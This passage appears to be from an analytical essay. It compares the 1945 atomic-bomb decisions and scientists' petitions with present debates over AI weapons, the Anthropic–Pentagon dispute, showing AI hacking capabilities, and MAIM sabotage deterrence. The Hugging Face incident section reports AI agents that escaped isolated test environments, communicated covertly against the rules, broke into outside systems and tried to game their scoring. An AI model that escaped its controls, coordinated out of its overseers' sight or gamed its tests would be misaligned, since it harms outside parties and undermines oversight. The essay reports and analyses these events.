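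The United States also had military reasons not to use atomic weapons in Korea. Korea offered few good targets, the stockpile was small and planners wanted it for a war in Europe, and the Soviet Union might have struck back at American allies. If the bomb had failed to stop the Chinese, it would also have looked less frightening afterwards. In May 1953 Eisenhower's advisers approved plans to widen the war, with atomic weapons, if the armistice talks failed. The talks succeeded in July, so nobody can say whether the taboo would have prevented atomic attacks if they had failed.

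Hiroshima clearly contributed to this reluctance. Truman's remark about innocent people in 1950 echoes what he told his cabinet the day after Nagasaki. But the bombings did not create a taboo by themselves. Most Americans approved of them in 1945, and the board that evaluated the Bikini tests, chaired by Karl Compton, later proposed that Congress let the president wage preventive war on countries acquiring the bomb. Tannenwald describes a norm that grew over years, helped by popular movements against nuclear weapons. One event that spurred these movements was a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini, whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A weapon could therefore cause revulsion without an attack on a city, although the Japanese public might have reacted less strongly without the memory of Hiroshima.

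Survey experiments have examined how much of this restraint the public shares. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans invented news stories about a terrorist group building a nuclear weapon in Syria. Respondents chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike that would kill similar numbers of civilians. When both were equally likely to work, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Roughly three in ten Americans therefore seem to have avoided nuclear weapons only when a conventional strike was just as likely to work, while about half avoided them even when it was half as likely to work.

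In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino recreated the 1945 decision more closely. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the advance stalls. The president can press on and lose 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by destroying a city.

| Attack on the Iranian city | Share preferring it to the ground war |
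|---|---|
| Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | About 56% |
| Nuclear, 2 million civilians killed | About 48% |
| Conventional, 100,000 civilians killed | About 67% |

The conventional attack was about eleven points more popular than the nuclear one with the same death toll, so respondents had some specific dislike of nuclear weapons, but it was much too weak to produce a majority against using them. When another group could choose a diplomatic settlement that left Iran's supreme leader as a figurehead, a deliberate parallel to Hirohito, about 40% still preferred the nuclear strike. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later found, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), that many people in Britain, France and Israel would also support nuclear use in some circumstances.

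These results do not refute Tannenwald directly, because she studied officials who had to live with the consequences of their decisions, while the respondents spent a few minutes considering a hypothetical war. They do weaken any argument that leaders hold back because voters would not forgive them. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells reply in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that support falls when respondents receive a vivid account of what a nuclear strike does to people. That gives some support to the view that bombing Hiroshima contributed to later restraint, since most such accounts come from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a demonstration over a barren island would have produced none. It also suggests that the restraint depends on people continuing to hear these accounts.

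## What the scientists' objections are used to argue about AI and autonomous weapons

People who argue about newer weapons also appeal to 1945, but draw opposite lessons from it. The head of an American defence software company used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" to urge engineers to build weapons with AI. An Austrian foreign minister later used it to call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### One phrase, two arguments

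Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment" at a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. According to the journal Ethik und Militär, he meant that legally binding rules were urgently needed and that political leaders were responsible for making them. The conference summary, quoted in AFP's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024), repeated the phrase and warned that geopolitical tensions could lead a scientific breakthrough "down a very dangerous path". More than 1,000 people attended, including officials from 144 countries. Klare (2024) reported in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* that they strongly supported regulation but did not settle what form it should take.

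Oppenheimer is an odd person to invoke for this appeal, because he signed the Scientific Panel's advice in favour of direct military use and, by Teller's account, discouraged Szilard's petition. Schallenberg's request was closer to that of Bohr, who wanted governments to reach an understanding before they began to compete. The Vienna conference came late by Bohr's standard. Tirone (2024) reported in *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine* that autonomous weapons were already spreading across battlefields, including those in Ukraine and Gaza.

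Nine months earlier, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023) had compared AI with the bomb for the opposite purpose. Alex Karp runs Palantir, whose software American and allied agencies use for target selection and mission planning, and he acknowledged that the company had a stake in the debate. His *New York Times* essay opened with Oppenheimer's remark that scientists build what is "technically sweet" and argue afterwards about what to do with it. Karp granted that fears about AI were "not unjustified" and wanted barriers to stop AI programs from connecting on their own to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. But he thought a halt would be a mistake because America's adversaries would not pause, and because successful negotiation often depends on a credible threat of force. He criticised Google and Microsoft employees who had protested against military contracts in 2018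 and 2019, and ended with the Einstein–Szilard letter of 1939 as a model of quick action.

Fortune (2023) described Karp as the latest of many people to compare AI with nuclear weapons, among them Christopher Nolan, the director of *Oppenheimer*. Karp does not mention Szilard's petitions of 1945, or that Szilard wrote to Roosevelt because he feared a German bomb. That fear was reasonable in 1939, but Germany had given up its bomb project by late 1944, and the American project went on without its original reason. Karp's claim that adversaries "will proceed" therefore needs to be checked for each adversary, and rechecked over time. The claim is better supported for the Soviet Union, since Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans told him.

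The dissenters of 1945 do not really contradict Karp, either. Franck's committee had helped to build the bomb and objected to how the government planned to reveal it. Someone could agree with Karp that the United States should build AI weapons and still oppose a particular use of them. Karp does not make the comparison, but the engineers he criticises are more like Rotblat, who left the project, than Szilard, who stayed and petitioned.

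### The treaty talks in Geneva

Schallenberg's appeal has not produced a treaty. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement on weapons that governments consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so a single country can block one.

The parties' review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations in the hope of a binding treaty within a year. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations,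 according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. That work will run until 2028.

Those involved disagreed about how bad this was. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it an important achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law found it disappointing but thought it could have been much worse. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, welcomed the result but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding agreement. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that, for now, the agreement adds no restrictions to existing humanitarian law.

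Some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single country could block it. Such a treaty might still help establish a norm, but it would probably not bind the large arms producers that resisted one in Geneva. The countries pressing hardest for restraint there were not the ones whose restraint would matter most. Bohr, by contrast, wanted to persuade the leaders of the country furthest ahead in building the bomb, and for a month in 1944 he thought he had succeeded with one of them.

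### Szilard as a case of risk reduction

People have also cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the danger. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced a 72-page study of this story. Katja Grace set out to check whether it was true and whether it held lessons for advanced AI, using primary and secondary sources and two interviews. MIRI cautioned that nobody had independently checked her conclusions.

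In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked how Szilard had expected his patent on the nuclear chain reaction to help, given that patents usually make an invention more public. The same question is worth asking about much of his career, because he pressed for work on the bomb in 1939 and again in 1944, then tried to restrain its use in 1945.

Each step Szilard took made sense as a response to the danger he saw at the time, first a German bomb and later an arms race with the Soviet Union. But this makes him a difficult model to follow, because Karp can accurately quote his views from 1939 and a campaigner against autonomous weapons can accurately quote his views from 1945. He was also right in 1945 about how soon the Soviet Union might become an atomic power, but predicting the risk gave him no way to reduce it.

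### "Pacing the Frontier"

The failure of the 1945 petitions might suggest that scientists should object earlier and in larger numbers. Employees of AI companies did both in 2026. On 28 July, 1,134 people at companies building the most advanced AI models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), they worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed.

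In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a call to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it more narrowly, as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI's endorsement of the letter, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, fits the narrower reading. The company said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

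The comparison with the petitions of 1945 does not come from the 2026 letter's signatories, and it favours them in some ways. Szilard's second petition came only eight days before the order to bomb, whereas the 2026 letter concerned tools that governments might need later. The 1945 petitions together had about 150 signatures and never reached Truman, but the 2026 letter was national news within a day.

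The 2026 letter also asked for much less than Szilard did. He wanted the president to withhold a particular weapon unless certain conditions were met. The 2026 signatories could agree that a brake was needed without agreeing on when to use it, which must have made the letter easier to sign. Their employers had little reason to object. Arthur Compton attached his own doubts when he sent the Franck Report to Stimson in 1945, but in 2026 one company's chief executive signed the letter and another company endorsed it. The letter was therefore more a joint request to Washington than a protest against management.

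Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies might want help. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all held back. A laboratory that slowed down alone could fall behind. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A sceptic could add that the leading companies might welcome a slowdown that preserved their lead.

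In 1945 the scientists' main difficulty was reaching Truman, who could have stopped the bombing with one instruction, and Szilard failed to reach him. The signatories of 2026 reached their audience easily because they objected early and collectively, but no one person can slow AI development everywhere.

Their freedom to speak also has limits. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Breaking a contract is much less dangerous than breaking wartime secrecy, but the risk can still keep people quiet.

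### Anthropic's refusal

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused a demand from the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). By Anthropic's account, in a court filing summarised by The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy and that September insisted on "all lawful uses". The company says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

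In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give up these two as well. He did not mention 1945, so the comparisons with it below are not his. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, writing that it was incompatible with democratic values and legal only where the law had not caught up. The government could already buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

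He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly on technical grounds, saying that current AI was not reliable enough and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He supported partly autonomous weapons, thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, and had offered to help make them more reliable. Szilard's petitions were different because he objected to what the bomb would do and never doubted that it would work.

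The government responded by treating Anthropic as a danger to national security. Most of the dates below come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February and 3 March | President Trump and Secretary Hegseth designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, order all federal agencies to stop using its products and ban defence contractors from doing any business with it |
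| 9 March | Anthropic files cases in California and Washington, D.C., against designations under two different laws |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the measures before her |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin gives final judgment largely for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules 2–1 for the department |
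| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | The government asks the full appeals court to refuse |

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising its views, and that the company had no backdoor access to models already running in national security systems. But she also wrote that the Department of Defense was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

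The appeals court majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the other law. It held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block uses the department considered authorised, and that the company's good intentions made no difference. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not affect the rest of the government. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it probably would, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

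Anthropic had a power that nobody at the Met Lab had. In 1945 the government owned the bomb, the uranium and the plants, so Rotblat could leave the project but could not withhold the weapon. Anthropic owns Claude, sells access to it and trains it not to do certain things. The nearest equivalent in 1945 would have been a bomb that its makers had designed not to explode over a city, which a military customer would understandably find alarming.

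The technology itself alarmed the judges in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, one judge called the model "a fundamental black box" and another called it unpredictable. Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. If the model is too unpredictable for the department to trust its maker, it seems too unpredictable to choose targets alone. Lin thought Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, which suggests that changing supplier would not solve the problem.

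The department could still get around Anthropic's refusal by changing supplier. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that OpenAI and Google were said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist military pressure to loosen their limits. Some also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. These employees are closer to the petitioners of 1945 than the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are, because they objected to a particular use of their own work while their employers were considering it. They also organised across rival companies, whereas Szilard could not get his petition circulated at Los Alamos. But a collective refusal works only if every capable supplier joins it.

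Anthropic's refusal was also narrow. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to any particular military operation. In March the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

### Who may decide on use

The case for leaving such decisions to elected governments starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president, and courts and legislatures can restrain one, but the public has no comparable power over a company's chief executive. A company that can veto lawful military uses could also veto ones that most citizens want, and its policy could change with its owners. *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, describes the Pentagon's position that no private vendor should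 dictate how it uses technology it has acquired. Writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of essential systems keeping control over lawful uses of them. Amodei conceded part of this when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

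The Scientific Panel offers some support for this view. Its members disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems, and modern engineers have no better claim to it. But by the same reasoning, the people who build a system are well placed to judge whether it works. Amodei's point about unreliable weapons falls within a developer's expertise, but his point about surveillance falls outside it, and he made that one as a citizen who happened to control something the government wanted.

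One defence of a refusal is that a company that will not supply something leaves the decision with the government, which can buy from a competitor or build its own. Lin made this point in March when she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". Another is that a standard of "any lawful use" offers little protection where there are few specific laws. No treaty specifically governed air war in 1945, and the first court to find the bombings illegal did so eighteen years later. Similarly, general humanitarian law now applies to autonomous weapons, but there will probably be no specific rules before 2028, if then. The United States was among the countries that resisted binding rules, so a developer who agreed to any lawful use would be accepting limits that its customer had helped to keep loose.

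This argument is strongest when a company walks away and weaker when it stays, as Anthropic wanted to, and keeps its restrictions inside systems that soldiers already depend on. Similarly, the government's case is a good reason to drop a supplier but a poor reason to forbid defence contractors from doing any business with that supplier, including non-military business.

The events of 1945 also complicate the argument for leaving these decisions to elected leaders, because it assumes that those leaders actually make them. Truman may never have seen the order to use the bomb, and he did not receive the scientists' objections, which might have helped him understand what the bomb would do to a city. Anthropic's objection was public, and Trump responded within a day by ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

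## Whether showing an AI capability can replace using it

Anthropic tried to keep its model out of certain weapons by refusing to supply it for them. The Franck committee had wanted a different kind of restraint, in which the government would demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before attacking anyone with it. A government or company with an AI system that can break into computers could also try demonstrating it before using it in an attack. But a cyberweapon may stop working once its target has seen it, a problem the Manhattan Project did not have.

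### When states reveal a new weapon

In political science, *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) asks when a state gains by revealing a secret military capability to a rival. It focuses mainly on "clandestine capabilities", which exploit a weakness that the rival could repair. A new tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but a cyberattack that disables North Korean missiles may not, as *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) explained. A state that keeps such a method secret preserves it for war but cannot use it to deter anyone. If the state only claims to have the method, the rival may not believe it, and if the state proves the claim, the rival can repair the weakness.

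Their answer depends on how unique the capability is, since losing it matters less to a state that can replace it, and on how easily the rival can respond.

| | Rival can respond easily | Rival can respond only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no substitute | Conceal. Example: an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems | Depends on the case |
| The state has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal. Example: American intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio, released in 1983 after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner |

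The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. In a podcast interview for International Security (2021), Long said that a state fighting a major war will simply use it. In a crisis, revealing it may gain little, because the rival can back down, repair the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. He thinks revealing is most useful in a long peacetime competition, where a state can hold on to what it gains. In the 1960s the United States hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, expecting the Soviets to find a remedy quickly if they knew. By the 1980s it believed they would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew about the tracking, and its admirals discussed the subject openly in Congress. One former official said the aim had been to show the Soviets that the problem was too hard for them to solve.

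On these variables, the atomic bomb was a mixed case in 1945. The United States had a reason for secrecy because it had very few bombs and no close substitute, although its fire raids could also destroy cities. But Japan could not fix the weakness that the bomb exploited, even if it moved people out of the cities or tried harder to shoot down lone aircraft, as Groves feared. This favoured showing the bomb. Long's point about timing fits the government's decision to use the bomb during a major war. It also helps explain why the Franck committee, which was thinking about the peacetime competition after the war, disagreed with the Scientific Panel.

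The theory fits the Soviet Union less well. Stalin responded to the bomb by building his own, which is different from repairing a weakness. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed the risk of technology spreading in this way in *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Green and Long.

A demonstration can replace an attack only if the audience can verify what it is shown and the demonstration does not use up the weapon, teach rivals to build one, or turn into an attack itself.

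### Flaws that someone repairs once they are known

Hackers often rely on a "zero-day", a software flaw that the program's maintainers do not yet know about. Once the maintainers learn of it, they can often fix it by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update. Long uses zero-days as his example of a capability that a state can easily lose by revealing it.

An AI model that finds such flaws remains useful after they are fixed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes testing the Astra model on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI was reporting to V8's maintainers. Fixing those two flaws would leave Astra able to look for more, much as a demonstration in 1945 would have used up one bomb but left the Manhattan Project's factories running.

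The supply of flaws may eventually shrink, though. Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The company promised not to release the model to the public and set up Project Glasswing, in which software vendors use it to find and repair flaws in their own products. A government that was saving some of those flaws for a war could no longer use them once they were repaired, but everyone who uses the software would be safer.

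A state that wants to deter a rival while keeping its weapon effective can try to show what the weapon does and hide how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false information about how they worked. By 1988, the CIA had seen no sign of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), reviewing their later article in *Article Review 145*, also recommends revealing what a system can do but not its technical details. Similarly, a model's test score can show a rival that the model broke into a well-protected browser but not which flaw it used, though the rival has to believe the score.

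### Proof on a simulated network

According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments thought they needed to verify Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview independently, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received early access to the model. AISI had been running the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

One of the AI Security Institute's tests is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimates would take human experts 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview it tested finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished in six of ten, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve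 before April 2025.

These simulations are probably the closest thing in AI to an explosion on a barren island. Oppenheimer objected that a demonstration would not convince anyone unless it destroyed something. The simulations meet this objection because they give the model a whole network to take over without harming anyone outside the test. The testers can also repeat the attack to see how often it succeeds, whereas a demonstration in 1945 would have been a single explosion.

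But a simulated company is only a rough guide to a real one with staff who notice intruders and respond. The Decoder also reports that the newest models have reached the limits of AISI's tests, so the tests can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

Convincing a rival is harder. Britain can reassure its allies about an American model, but Chinese officials would have little reason to trust the result of a test they could not run themselves. Giving them the model to test would reveal much of what the United States wanted to protect. Verifying a demonstration would have been easier in 1945, because a foreign observer could have inspected the crater without learning how implosion worked.

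A company's own tests are weaker evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built the second test with the 20 newer flaws. This was a sensible check, but OpenAI designed and scored the test itself, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI also had a reason not to exaggerate Astra's abilities, because the high risk rating it gave the model required stronger safeguards, which delayed parts of the release.

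### What rivals learn from a demonstration

The Franck committee expected the first public sign of the bomb to start an arms race, and advised keeping the bomb secret if international control was impossible. Similarly, if an AI company announces that its model can attack well-protected systems, rivals learn that the skill is attainable and worth paying for.

The argument for publicizing an AI capability is that rivals will probably develop it anyway and defenders need time to prepare. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities". The Franck committee also doubted that secrecy could last, but thought a few years of it might be worth having. Keeping a lead of a few months in AI secret would benefit a country less, but those months could still be very useful to people repairing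 software.

A demonstration can also discourage a rival. An article in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the United States' successful uses of this approach against the Soviet Union. The approach depends on the rival being unable to catch up, which the Franck committee did not believe of the Soviet Union in 1945 and which is doubtful of China now. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) reports that R1, the model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and that senior American policymakers said it had surprised them.

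Announcing that an AI can hack is unlikely to start an AI race between the United States and China, because one is already under way, but it could draw more effort into hacking. Whether the warning is worth that risk depends on how quickly defenders act on it and how much the announcement reveals beyond the fact that the capability exists.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, in environments meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI acknowledged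 its part five days later.

The agents, OpenAI's term for models carrying out long tasks on their own, were looking for ways to pass the test. It included 198 exercises that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but they found a way to message one another, and 93% of the exercises they discussed were among those 198. Many agents kept going after they had the right answer because they wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it. The break-in did not improve their scores. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but it had still broken into the company's systems.

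A weapons test can also do unplanned damage, as the second explosion at Bikini did. But unlike a bomb, which explodes where the crew puts it, an AI agent takes further actions that the testers have not chosen. OpenAI had also run the agents with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have, because it wanted to measure what the agents could do. It is hard to test a model's full abilities without reducing its safeguards, so the barriers around the test have to be much stronger.

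Some of the failure was ordinary mismanagement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. The company says that in late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission, but that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how important this was.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its test environments, which it said came at "great cost and delays" to its research. It then tested models on the hardest ExploitGym exercises, with added decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, attacked the decoys in 56% of runs without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it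 already understood, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

The incident was also more convincing than a simulation. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and had described the attacker as an autonomous AI system before OpenAI came forward. That account was hard to dismiss as marketing. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Oppenheimer might have seen it as support for his view that a demonstration could not replace use. But AISI's simulations had already shown that a model could take over a network, and governments could have acted on that evidence without waiting for a real victim.

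### Withholding a product and withholding a weapon

On 1 September OpenAI said it would release Astra soon but limit the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules, which OpenAI defines as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

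Other customers would get a version with stronger restrictions. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate monitoring to catch the attempts that get past the model. Anthropic avoided this problem with Mythos Preview by not offering it to the public.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's release limits control who may have a product. They do not, by themselves, stop a government from attacking anyone with a model it has permission to use. They have more in common with the Manhattan Project's secrecy, which kept the bomb out of other hands and left the government free to use it, than with the restraint that scientists asked for in 1945. The Franck committee and Szilard wanted a government to hold back a weapon it already possessed. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was closer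 to that, because it was about what the military could do with a model it already had.

Limiting a product is also easier for a company to accept. OpenAI can still sell to approved customers, and the limits can be temporary. If other developers soon reach the same level, as OpenAI expects, the main benefit will be the extra time defenders had to fix their software.

A demonstration is much more likely to succeed as a warning to people who want to protect themselves than as a way of forcing an enemy to give in. A software company that learns of a flaw in its product has good reason to fix it, so showing an AI capability can work without any attack. Japan's leaders would have had to respond to a demonstration by surrendering, which most of them were trying to avoid.

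### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers depends on forcing a rival to hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate them by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

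*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM relies on acting first, while nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. It compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.

Green and Long's trade-off is a serious problem for this plan. A state with a secret way into a rival's data centres cannot prove this without giving the rival a chance to close it off. A missile would still work after the rival learned of it, but threatening to fire one is far more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by other means, deterrence would depend entirely on such threats and become dangerously unstable.

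Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects will remain vulnerable for some time. Data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and fixing this would take time and money that developers would rather spend on research. If they are right, a state could reveal some of its means of sabotage without losing them all. But the July incident has already led OpenAI to tighten its security, and measures that protect a company against its own agents may also make it harder for foreign governments to attack.

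They also suggest that if talks fail, a state could use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. This is close to what some people in 1945 meant by a military demonstration. The sabotage might do less harm than a full attack, but it would still be an attack, and the rival might retaliate.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr reviewed the proposal for the research organisation RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) and doubt that the threat would work. They argue that a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as it would through sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the rival down and steer it away from the riskiest methods. That is plausible, but a smaller benefit than preventing the attempt.

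The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks the bigger problem is that neither side can see clearly what the other is doing. In AI Frontiers, he imagines China buying chips for a national cloud-computing service and the United States attacking because it mistakes the purchase for a rush to superintelligence. The United States could also miss a new algorithm that put China ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a state that has promised to sabotage threatening projects is under more pressure to act on a false alarm.

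MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and Wildeford makes a similar complaint in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that vague threats can deter. No one has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas AI research may become automated gradually, and governments could disagree for months about whether a rival had crossed the line.

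MAIM's supporters mainly hope it will give states some years to agree on inspections. Long's point about crises also applies here, because the delay is worth little unless states reach that agreement before the rival repairs its weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* says one advantage of deterrence is that it would slow both sides, but does not expect it to stop progress permanently.

Mueller and Mazarr, two of the three RAND reviewers, have also backed approaches that rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks without slowing its progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A government that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough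 would have less reason to attack on uncertain evidence and would not need to show anyone a secret weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm everyone else, so they would probably reply that no country could count on surviving a rival's breakthrough.
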